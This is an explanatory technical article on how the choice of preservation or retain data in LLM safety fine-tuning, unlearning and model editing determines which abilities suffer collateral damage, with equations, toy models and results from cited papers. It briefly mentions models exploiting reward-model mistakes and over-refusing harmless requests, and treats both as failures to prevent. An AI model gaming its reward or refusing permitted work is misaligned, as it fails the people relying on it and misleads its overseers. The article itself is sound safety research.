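# How the choice of preservation data shapes what safety fine-tuning damages

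## What is preservation data, and where does safety training use it?

Safety fine-tuning trains a finished language model further so that it refuses, forgets or avoids something. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using a far smaller and more specific set of examples than the original training did. The model uses the same weights for cookery, French grammar and virology, so a change meant for one subject can affect the others. Developers therefore usually add a second set of examples, called preservation data, on which the model should behave exactly as before.

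In a much-copied example, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a method called RMU to try to make open models forget knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. RMU trained each model on research papers about those topics from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training scrambled the model's internal activity on the papers while keeping it stable on the Wikipedia text.

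A question such as how a flu virus gets into a cell may well appear in neither dataset. It resembles the papers because it is about virology, but it is harmless, and the developers would like the model to keep answering it. If it is in neither dataset, no term in the training objective covers it. Li and colleagues recognized that RMU cannot locate exactly where the hazardous knowledge ends when only WikiText marks what should stay.

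In unlearning, the branch of safety training that tries to remove knowledge, the PubMed papers are called the forget set and WikiText the retain set. "Unchanged" means matching the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the intervention.

Many methods measure drift from that copy with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. For two such sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$,

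$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where the sum runs over every possible token $x$. The value is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The order matters. Suppose the reference model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, so that the rarer answer has nearly vanished. With the reference model in first place (forward KL) the divergence is about 0.43. With the fine-tuned model first (reverse KL) it is only 0.18. Forward KL charges more for dropping something the old model used to say.

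### The retain set on paper and in practice

In theory, the retain set is enormous. If $D$ is all the training data and $D_F$ is the forget set, the retain set is $D_R = D \setminus D_F$. The ideal outcome is the model a developer would get by training from scratch on $D_R$ alone.

*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) explains that all the data outside the forget set is too vast to fine-tune on, so methods typically train on a small subset of counterexamples to the forget set, called the "retain set". Developers often couldn't use all the remaining data anyway. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites limits on storage, privacy and access, and builds an approximate retain set from material close in subject to the forget set and general text from WikiText. It uses the same symbol, $D_R$, for the approximate set and the complete one. This shorthand is common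 and harmless enough in a derivation, but a reader can easily mistake a claim about the sample for one about everything the model knows.

Preservation data does not have to come from the model's training data. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) requires only "normal" prompts from a different domain than the undesirable prompts, with responses written by a human or an AI.

Preservation data can also be confused with test data. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) gives MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, as the "retained set" of the WMDP benchmark. But Li and colleagues used WikiText to train their models and MMLU to test them after unlearning. The MMLU questions could therefore show whether unlearning had damaged the models, but they played no part in preventing that damage.

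### Four ways to hold a model still

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training and $\alpha$ sets how heavily preservation counts against forgetting. The preservation data enters through the second term. Below, $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the reference model and $D_R$ for the sampled retain set.

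**Ordinary loss, or replay.** The simplest choice is to go on training the model on retained examples in the usual way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its recorded answer, $y_t$ the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ the probability the model gives to $y_t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the retain set. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a shared competition in unlearning, lists the combination as "gradient difference". The method trains in reverse on the forget set, which makes its answers less likely, and trains normally on the retain set. *LUME* (2025), a benchmark with several unlearning tasks, reports that how well this works depends on the size of the retain set.

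Replay is also used outside unlearning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, some trained with pretraining text mixed in and some without. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the added term as $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$, which rewards the model $\pi_\theta$, with weight $\gamma$, for giving high probability to documents $x$ from the pretraining corpus. Neither formula uses the reference model, so replay trains the model to predict the recorded text whether or not the old model would have generated it.

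**A KL penalty on retained examples.** The alternative is to copy the old model's probabilities. Yao and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D_R} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The dot means "every possible next token", so the penalty compares the probabilities the old and new models assign to all tokens at each position, including the runner-up tokens that replay ignores. The researchers used this penalty because ordinary loss had not kept normal behaviour steady enough in their trials. They chose the forward direction to make the new model cover everything the old one covered.

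**Matching internal activations.** A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a list of numbers for every token, its activations. RMU compares those lists and leaves the output probabilities alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t\in x} \big\|M_\theta(t) - M_{\theta_0}(t)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model in training, and $M_{\theta_0}(t)$ is the reference model's activation for the same token at the same layer. The double bars denote the distance between the two activations, and $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it.

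In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same loss for a different purpose, to derail a model when it starts to produce something harmful. The weight on preservation starts at zero and rises over the run until it equals the weight on derailing at the last step.

The fourth approach, **null-space projection**, comes from model editing, which changes particular facts in a model by modifying its weights directly. One layer of the model multiplies each incoming vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. An edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$, which changes the layer's output by $\Delta k$. To keep the layer's outputs on the preservation data unchanged, the edit must satisfy $\Delta K_0 = 0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the incoming vectors from that data.

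MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treats this as a preference. Its objective adds the squared error on old associations to the squared error on new ones and looks for the best compromise. The solution is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\big(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[k k^{\top}\big],$$

where $K_1$ holds the inputs for the new facts, $R$ is the error that the edit must correct, and $\lambda$ weights old knowledge against new. The preservation data appears only in $C_0$, a summary of which directions the old inputs point in and how strongly.

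Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turn the preference into a constraint. They find the eigenvectors of $K_0 K_0^{\top}$, which are directions in the space of inputs, each with an eigenvalue that records how strongly the preserved inputs point that way. They throw out the directions with substantial eigenvalues, collect the remaining ones as the columns of $\hat U$, and filter the edit through $P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$. In the exact case,

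$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0,$$

so the layer's output on every preserved input stays as it was. Picture the preserved inputs as arrows lying flat on a floor: an edit that responds only to height cannot disturb any of them.

Real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as null. Wang and colleagues, who carry the idea over to unlearning, work out what such a cut-off costs. With threshold $\gamma$, retained activations $H_R$ and the corresponding filter $N$,

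$$\|\Delta N H_R\|_F \le \sqrt{\gamma}\, \|\Delta N\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the overall size of a matrix. The disturbance to retained activations is therefore at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the size of the edit. A smaller $\gamma$ protects better and leaves fewer directions in which to forget. If the forget set's activations lie entirely inside the protected directions, no permitted edit can touch them at all.

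The first three methods penalise changes in how the model handles the preservation data, but training may still make those changes if they improve forgetting enough. Projection prevents most of them in advance. None of the four methods includes a term for text outside the preservation sample.

### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has no retain set by that name. The model writes answers to a list of prompts, a second network (the reward model, trained on human preferences) scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers with high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective:

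$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is now the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $y$ an answer it has just written, $r(x,y)$ the answer's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is mainly meant to stop the model from drifting into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. In practice, programs estimate it token by token, as $\beta$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the token written. If the model in training gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the penalty is $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$.

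The preservation data here is the training prompts together with the model's own answers to them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) states that the divergence is an average over the situations that the model being trained reaches. Developers choose the prompts for what they teach, but that choice also determines where the penalty can detect a change.

What counts as "unchanged" also depends on the direction of the KL penalty and the choice of reference model. The penalty is reverse KL, which stayed small in the example above even when a rarer answer almost disappeared. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, in which case the penalty keeps the model close to a version that training has already changed.

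### What has served as preservation data

There are fewer choices of preservation data than the number of methods might suggest. TruthfulQA, in the first row below, is a set of questions that test whether a model repeats falsehoods. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) used 817 samples from it as the retain set for three unlearning methods.

| Method | Preservation data | Who chose it | Reason given |
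|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | TruthfulQA for harmful answers; BookCorpus for *Harry Potter* text | Yao and colleagues | Same format as the forget set |
| Three unlearning methods under re-examination | 817 TruthfulQA samples | Ko and colleagues | Convention from the earlier work |
| RMU | WikiText | Li and colleagues | Distinct content avoids relearning the hazardous material |
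| MEMIT | Activations on Wikipedia text | Meng and colleagues | Original inputs unavailable; a random sample stands in |
| AlphaEdit | Activations for 100,000 Wikipedia facts | Fang and colleagues | Full knowledge inaccessible; follows MEMIT |
| Circuit breakers | UltraChat conversations and XSTest; extra refusals for Llama-3 | Zou and colleagues | Keep benign behaviour and existing refusals intact |
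| InstructGPT | Prompts from OpenAI's API, through the KL penalty; pretraining text in one version | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Pretraining text was to repair losses on public language tests |

The reasons given by Yao and colleagues and Li and colleagues don't conflict, because one concerns format and the other subject matter. Yao and colleagues worried that if every forget example is a question and every retained one is a passage from a book, a model would learn to tell them apart by format and never unlearn the content. Li and colleagues worried that retained biology might reteach the biology they had just removed. They had collected retain sets specific to biology and computer security, but left them out of RMU and published them for later methods to use.

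Some of the choices are inherited from earlier work. *AnyEdit++* (2026), an editing method for long passages, still gathers its statistics from 100,000 Wikipedia samples because that is the standard MEMIT setting. Few of the reasons in the table concern coverage, meaning whether the sample represents what people will keep asking the model. Meng and colleagues come closest, but they assume that a random sample of inputs can represent the knowledge already stored in the model.

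### Removal, damage and refusal

If the model from the opening case now answers a question about viruses badly, we can't tell from that alone whether the training went wrong.

When a model can no longer answer an innocent question well, its developers may have meant to remove that knowledge. Li and colleagues listed the engineering of viral vectors (viruses adapted to carry genes) as a hazardous area, knowing that gene therapy depends on it. A gene therapist who gets a useless answer has lost something valuable, but the developers chose to accept that loss.

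Collateral damage is loss that nobody chose. Ko and colleagues call one form of it a knowledge hole. A question counts as a hole only if it is valid, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it. Because of the last condition, a harmless question about what COVID-19 is does not count if the forget set includes a definition of COVID-19. The same bad answer can therefore be successful unlearning or damage, depending on the forget set.

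In over-refusal, a model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, but may still know the answer. *CURaTE*, by Bae and colleagues, shows the difference between refusing to answer and losing the knowledge, because it never alters the language model's weights. A separate program compares each prompt with a stored list of things to forget and returns a stock refusal when the similarity passes a threshold. If a harmless prompt passes the threshold, the model still has the knowledge, and raising the threshold would restore the answer. After fine-tuning, refusal and lost knowledge are harder to tell apart, because a model that refuses may or may not still have the knowledge.

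Preventing over-refusal also requires different preservation data. WikiText contains encyclopedia articles rather than requests, so preserving a model's behavior on it doesn't train the model to answer harmless requests that sound alarming. Zou and colleagues included XSTest, a dataset focused on exaggerated refusals, in their retain set alongside ordinary conversations.

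## Why does protecting a sample leave the rest unprotected?

Replay, the KL penalty and activation matching measure different things, but each of them adds up a cost over the sampled examples and over nothing else. If $c(x_i;\theta)$ is the cost on example $x_i$, all three have the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x_i;\theta).$$

In the opening case, the $x_i$ are Wikipedia passages. Training could ruin the model's answer about how a flu virus enters a cell without changing the sum, as long as the model's output on those passages stayed the same. The sum would increase only if the weight change that ruined the answer also altered the output on the passages. Null-space projection doesn't use such a sum, but it also depends only on the sampled inputs.

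Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, calculate how much freedom this leaves. If a model has $d$ weights and the retain set has $N$ examples with independent loss gradients, the weight settings that keep all $N$ losses unchanged form a surface of dimension $d-N$. The 817 TruthfulQA samples that Ko and colleagues used would therefore put 817 constraints on a model with seven billion weights. A KL penalty adds more constraints, but they concern the same 817 samples. Many of the free directions are presumably harmless, but nothing in the loss separates those from the ones that virology depends on.

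The KL penalty also has no effect on the first training step. The model and the reference model start out identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. The penalty affects training only once the model's outputs on the sample have changed.

Limiting an average only loosely limits the change on each example, even within the sample. With ordinary loss, improvement on some retained examples can offset deterioration on others. KL terms can't cancel this way because none is negative, but an average divergence of 0.01 over 817 samples still allows a divergence of 8 on one sample and none on the rest. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, found this problem with image classifiers. While repairing damage to retained images, they held the mean loss on the forget set steady so that the model would not relearn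 that set, but accuracy on it rose anyway. The loss had fallen to almost zero on some forget-set images and risen on others, which kept the mean steady.

In text, a preservation loss is also averaged over tokens. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, give the example of a sentence naming *Carrie* as Stephen King's first published novel, in which only the title conveys the fact. The average gives that title no more weight than the word "is", even though they found that unlearning changes a model's probabilities much more at such tokens than elsewhere.

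### Where the damage goes in a model with three weights

None of this shows that the unprotected abilities will suffer. A very small model makes it easier to see when they do. It has three weights, and its output is $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the sum of each input coordinate multiplied by its matching weight.

Safety fine-tuning must lower the model's output on a target input $(1,1,1)$ by 3. The model also has three skills worth keeping, represented by the inputs $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. We assume that training finds the smallest weight change $\Delta$ that produces the required outputs, as gradient descent does in a linear model.

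With no protection, the smallest change is $\Delta = (-1,-1,-1)$. The target falls by 3, and each skill falls by 1.

If we protect the first skill, its weight can't move, so the whole reduction must come from the other two, and $\Delta = (0,-1.5,-1.5)$. Each unprotected skill now loses 1.5 instead of 1. Protecting two skills gives $\Delta = (0,0,-3)$, and the third loses 3. Protecting all three leaves no weight free to move, so the edit is impossible.

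The total loss stays at 3 whenever the edit succeeds, because the target is the sum of the three skills and their changes must add up to the change in the target. Protecting one skill here therefore moves the damage to the others without reducing the total. A penalty moves less of the damage. Minimizing the squared size of the update plus the squared change on the first skill gives $\Delta = (-0.6,-1.2,-1.2)$.

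The outcome changes if the target has a fourth coordinate that none of the skills uses, so that it becomes $(1,1,1,1)$. With all three skills protected, $\Delta = (0,0,0,-3)$ then lowers the target by 3 and leaves the skills unchanged.

| Skills protected | Loss on each unprotected skill, target $(1,1,1)$ | Loss on each unprotected skill, target $(1,1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 |
| One | 1.5 | 1 |
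| Two | 3 | 1.5 |
| Three | Edit impossible | No skill loses anything |

The last column is only partly reassuring. A harmless edit exists from the start, but training doesn't find it until the sample covers all three skills. Until then, protecting each additional skill increases the damage to the skills still unprotected.

The target's fourth coordinate also has to be large enough. If the target were $(1,1,1,0.1)$, the fourth weight would have to fall by 30, which would damage the output for any other input that used that coordinate even slightly. So the outcome depends on whether the target has its own direction, a feature that the model uses for the target and for little else that anyone wants to keep.

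In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for linear models that learn one task after another. Their smallest case has three inputs. The first task contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second contains only $x_3$. $x_2$ overlaps with both $x_1$ and $x_3$, which don't overlap with each other. Learning $x_3$ increases the error on $x_2$ but not on $x_1$. If the developer replays $x_2$ to protect it, the error moves to $x_1$. If $x_1$ occurs in nearly every earlier task and $x_2$ in only one, the replay does far more harm than good.

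Mahdaviyeh and colleagues construct pairs of tasks for which replaying even randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. They also trained a small neural network to tell handwritten 0s from 6s, and then 1s from 7s. Replaying a couple of examples of the old digits made it forget more than replaying none, and replay helped only with four or more examples. When the network learned to tell 0s from 1s first, and then 6s from 7s, replay helped throughout. These experiments add a task, whereas unlearning removes something, but the algebra of overlapping inputs is the same.

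### Testing for a direction of its own

Language models don't come with labelled coordinates, so Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used training to separate biology from other subjects. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. They let biology articles update only a small reserved group of weights for part of the training, ranging from none of it to all of it across the models. The longer this restriction lasted, the further apart the models' internal representations of biology and other subjects became. The researchers then tried to remove biology from all six models with the same data and the same three unlearning methods.

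When the models had forgotten equally, the least separated model lost about four times as much on the retained subjects as the most separated ones under two of the methods, weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under the third method, which pushes the weights away from their old values while training on retained text, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

Medicine, chemistry and earth science border on biology but were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Unlearning damaged them more than it damaged the retained subjects. Separation reduced this damage about fourfold under weighted gradient ascent, but RMU's results showed no clear order. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models besides separation. Even so, this is better evidence than a comparison of unlearning methods on one fixed model,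 since neither the data nor the algorithm can explain the difference.

Ordinary training may do very little to separate the gradients of examples to be forgotten from those of examples to be retained. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares these gradients in image classifiers using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It reports values of 0.990 and 0.999 for two standard networks, so a step that raises the loss on the forget set has almost the same direction as one that raises it on the retain set. The gradients were closer to perpendicular in "grokked" networks, which have trained long past the point of fitting their data and begun to generalize.

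### What one step of gradient ascent does to another example

The toy model jumped straight to the final weights. Following a single training step shows which examples get hurt, and by how much.

Take a linear model with weights $\theta$ and an example to forget, with input $x_f$ and recorded answer $y_f$. The model's error on it is $r_f = \theta\cdot x_f - y_f$, and the squared loss is $r_f^2$. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights is $2 r_f x_f$. Gradient ascent moves the weights along the gradient, with step size $\eta$, to make the loss bigger:

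$$\theta' = \theta + 2\eta\, r_f\, x_f.$$

For any other input $x_q$, the output changes by

$$\theta'\cdot x_q - \theta\cdot x_q = 2\eta\, r_f\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle.$$

The last factor is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It's zero for inputs that share no features and large for inputs that share many. The step size and the error are the same for every $x_q$, so the change varies between examples only through the inner product. In the three-weight model, the target's inner product was 1 with each skill and 3 with itself, so a drop of 3 on the target came with a drop of 1 on each skill.

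The error on the forgotten example also grows by a factor of $1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$ at each training step. If $x_f$ has length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.05, ten steps multiply the error by about 2.6 and a hundred steps by almost 14,000. The damage to neighbours accelerates with it, so stopping a little late can do much more damage.

However, if the model fits the forgotten example perfectly, $r_f$ is zero and gradient ascent doesn't change the model. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves this for a wide class of models. When a model fits all its training data exactly, methods that rely on loss gradients change it only through any random noise they include.

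### Localized collateral forgetting

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use this calculation to predict where unlearning goes wrong. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set, because deleting data can legitimately make a model worse at related things. A model that has seen half as many pictures of couches should be worse at couches, and a comparison with the original model would count that as damage. Dolgova and Stich count only the loss that retraining would have avoided, and they call it localized collateral forgetting when it concentrates near the forget set.

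Their proposition on gradient ascent concerns linear regression with $n$ training examples, from which the developer deletes one. After $T$ steps, the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds the retrained model's by

$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2\; c(T,\eta,x_f)\;\sigma^2 + O_p(1/n),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the recorded answers and $c$ is the same for every retained example. The inner product appears squared because the loss is squared, so twice the overlap means four times the damage. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows, and it includes the difference between the original model and the retrained one. In a large dataset, almost all the excess error comes from the ascent steps themselves.

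A further proposition covers random labelling, another common unlearning method, which trains the model on the forget set with labels chosen by coin flip. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, every update is a combination of the forget inputs. The prediction on a retained input therefore changes through that input's projection onto the forget inputs, the part of it that some combination of them can reproduce. If training runs to convergence with weight decay, the model gives every input a fifty-fifty prediction, including inputs outside the forget set.

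Retain-set fine-tuning helps with the retained examples. Dolgova and Stich consider the most favorable case, in which the developer trains on the complete retain set alongside the random labels. In the limit of vanishing weight decay, the model then agrees with the retrained model on every retained training example, but it need not agree on any other input.

Suppose a linear model takes inputs with two coordinates. The only retained input is $(1,0)$, with a score of 2, which the model converts into a probability of 88%. The forgotten input is $(1,1)$. A model retrained on the retained input alone has weights $(2,0)$ and gives a score of 2 to both inputs, and also to a new input $(1,0.5)$ that lies between them. Unlearning with random labels moves the forgotten input's score to 0, while replay keeps the retained input's score at 2, so the unlearned model has weights $(2,-2)$. It gives the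 new input a score of 1, or 73%, instead of the retrained model's 88%. A test on the retained data would not detect this difference, because both models give the retained input a score of 2.

Dolgova and Stich experimented on image classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they deleted the 9s. The digits whose internal representations lay closest to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining, both with gradient ascent and with random labels applied to the forget set alone.

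They then deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes. Some versions replaced the random labels on the deleted images with the predictions of a "teacher", a small network trained on part of the retained images. All figures are percentages of images the model classified correctly.

| Model | All retained training images | Retained couches | Unseen test couches |
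|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images only | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 |
| Retained images, and a teacher trained on random ones | 99.4 | 97.6 | 37.6 |
| Retained images, and a teacher trained on those nearest the deleted couches | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the retained couch images by a third, but accuracy on all retained images fell by only 1.3 points because those couch images make up about half a percent of them. When the researchers deleted 90% of the couch images, the model recognized 32.4% of the remaining ones after gradient ascent, compared with 98.8% after retraining.

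The two teacher versions come closest to testing the claim about complete retain sets, because both trained on every retained image. Both scored within about two points of the retrained model on retained couches, but fell 12.0 and 6.6 points short of it on couches they had never seen. Results varied by several points between runs, so the gap between the two teachers is weak evidence that one is better. There is stronger evidence that both fell further short on unseen couches than on retained ones.

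Two methods in the table fit this pattern less well. Random labelling lowered accuracy on the retained couches but matched the retrained model on unseen ones. Fine-tuning on retained images alone did little harm but also caused little forgetting. The model still recognized 79.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% after retraining.

Dolgova and Stich did not test language models, and their forget sets were unusually uniform, but later work has found the same pattern in text. Xu and colleagues report that retained facts closer to the forget set are damaged more. *GONE* (2026) found that facts whose representations resembled those of the forgotten facts drifted most, although the gap between the most and least similar quarters was only about 10%. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also found that damage decreased with distance from the forget set in every setting tested.

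### When protection spreads beyond the sample

By the same algebra, protecting a sample can also protect other inputs, to the extent that they share its features. In the three-weight model, consider an input $(1,0.1,0)$ that appears in no retain set. With no protection, its output falls by 1.1. Protecting $(1,0,0)$ reduces the fall to 0.15, because the two inputs share their main feature. More generally, keeping a linear model's outputs fixed on a set of inputs also keeps them fixed on every linear combination of those inputs.

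This probably explains why unlearned models still write grammatical English. Every Wikipedia passage uses grammar, so a change that broke it would immediately raise the preservation loss. The flu question uses the same grammar as Wikipedia but draws on virology that overlaps with the forget set, so a retain set of general articles can protect the model's grammar without doing much to protect the virology needed to answer the question.

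Protecting a broad enough sample of text can also protect much that is outside it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Plain fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty almost eliminated this drop, whether it was applied to text the model had generated from only a start-of-document marker or to another model's training data. Neither sample was a collection of test questions. But ordinary replay of the other model's data made forgetting worse than no replay, possibly because it taught the model an unfamiliar mix of text.

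Marek and colleagues also found a limit like the missing fourth coordinate. They trained a model of six million weights on English, then on Spanish. A version trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight learned Spanish under a KL penalty without losing its English. A version trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity and lost one language as it learned the other. Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so the second case is realistic.

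These results are encouraging, but Verilog is very different from general-knowledge questions, and learning it doesn't require the model to get worse at anything. In unlearning, the questions at risk are those that share features with the forget set, which is why broad text is least likely to protect them.

### Why the linear argument may fail in deep networks

Deep networks aren't linear, although a single small step treats them almost as if they were. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula for a language model's first output token. Training on prompt $x$ with answer $y$ changes the log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ by

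$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y).$$

Here $G$ is the change that the training example calls for, and $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. $K$, the neural tangent kernel, replaces the inner product and measures how much the two prompts' outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In a linear model, it equals $\langle x', x\rangle$. $K$ can be small for prompts that look alike and large for prompts that look unrelated.

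The approximation leaves out an error that grows with the square of the step size. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows what this means for an update $g$ that is perpendicular to the gradient of the retain loss and should therefore be harmless. The loss still changes by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g^{\top} H\, g,$$

where $H$ describes how the retain loss curves around the current weights. Doubling the step quadruples this remainder. Steep curvature can make it large even when the first-order calculation predicts no harm at all.

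$K$ can also change during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that $K$ stays nearly fixed only in very wide networks with small learning rates, though it also cites evidence that the relative influence of one prompt on another stays roughly stable while language models are fine-tuned. Training might build a new feature that separates virology from weapons work, giving the target the direction of its own that it lacked, or it might merge features that used to be distinct.

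There is still a reasonable case for trusting the simple theory. Unlearning begins with a model that has finished training, and *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues that local approximations are most accurate at this point. Dolgova and Stich's classifier supports this for a single step of gradient ascent, after which the retained images most similar to the forget set had already lost the most accuracy. But gradient ascent moves the model away from that starting point at an accelerating rate, so the theory is likely to be better at predicting which examples are damaged first than how badly they will be damaged by the end.

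Some damage doesn't depend on overlap between prompts. A model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so pushing one answer down raises others. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and gradient ascent pushes down the fourth. It also raises the other raw scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer gains most. After one step of size 1 on the raw scores, the first answer rises to 0.80, while the second and third fall to 0.14 and 0.06, even though training targeted only the fourth. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the suppressed answer was less likely to begin with.

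## Does swapping the retain set change what unlearning damages?

If damage depends on what a question shares with the forget set and the retain set, replacing the retain set should change which questions the model answers less well after unlearning. Chang and Lee (2025) tested this most directly in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* They kept the forget set fixed, changed only the retain set, and measured the effect on several kinds of retained question.

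The forget set contains 150 questions about ten public figures, and three neighbour sets contain questions about other people. Suppose one question in the forget set is "When was J. K. Rowling born?" The domain neighbour set covers people in the same profession, so it might include "Which river did Mark Twain work on as a steamboat pilot?" The entity neighbour set covers people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it, such as Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films. The syntactic neighbour set covers unrelated people but repeats the wording, as in "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

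To compare wording, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder. They then counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one masked question, $s_1'$, into another, $s_2'$:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,\,|s_2'|)}.$$

The Rowling and Mandela questions both become "When was {X} born?", so their similarity is 1. Changing "When" to "Where" takes two edits in a 19-character string, which lowers the similarity to 0.89. Questions count as similar at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below, and all the domain and entity questions had to count as different. Similarity is measured by characters, not grammar, so "similarly worded" describes this set better than "syntactic".

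Chang and Lee used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent makes the recorded answers less likely. IDK trains the model to reply "I don't know", and DPO (direct preference optimization) trains it to prefer such a reply to the recorded answer. NPO (negative preference optimization) keeps only the part of DPO that pushes the recorded answer down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

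Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. NPO's gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta \log (p_\theta/p_{\theta_0}))$. Gradient ascent speeds up as the answer becomes unlikely, but NPO slows down because this factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0.

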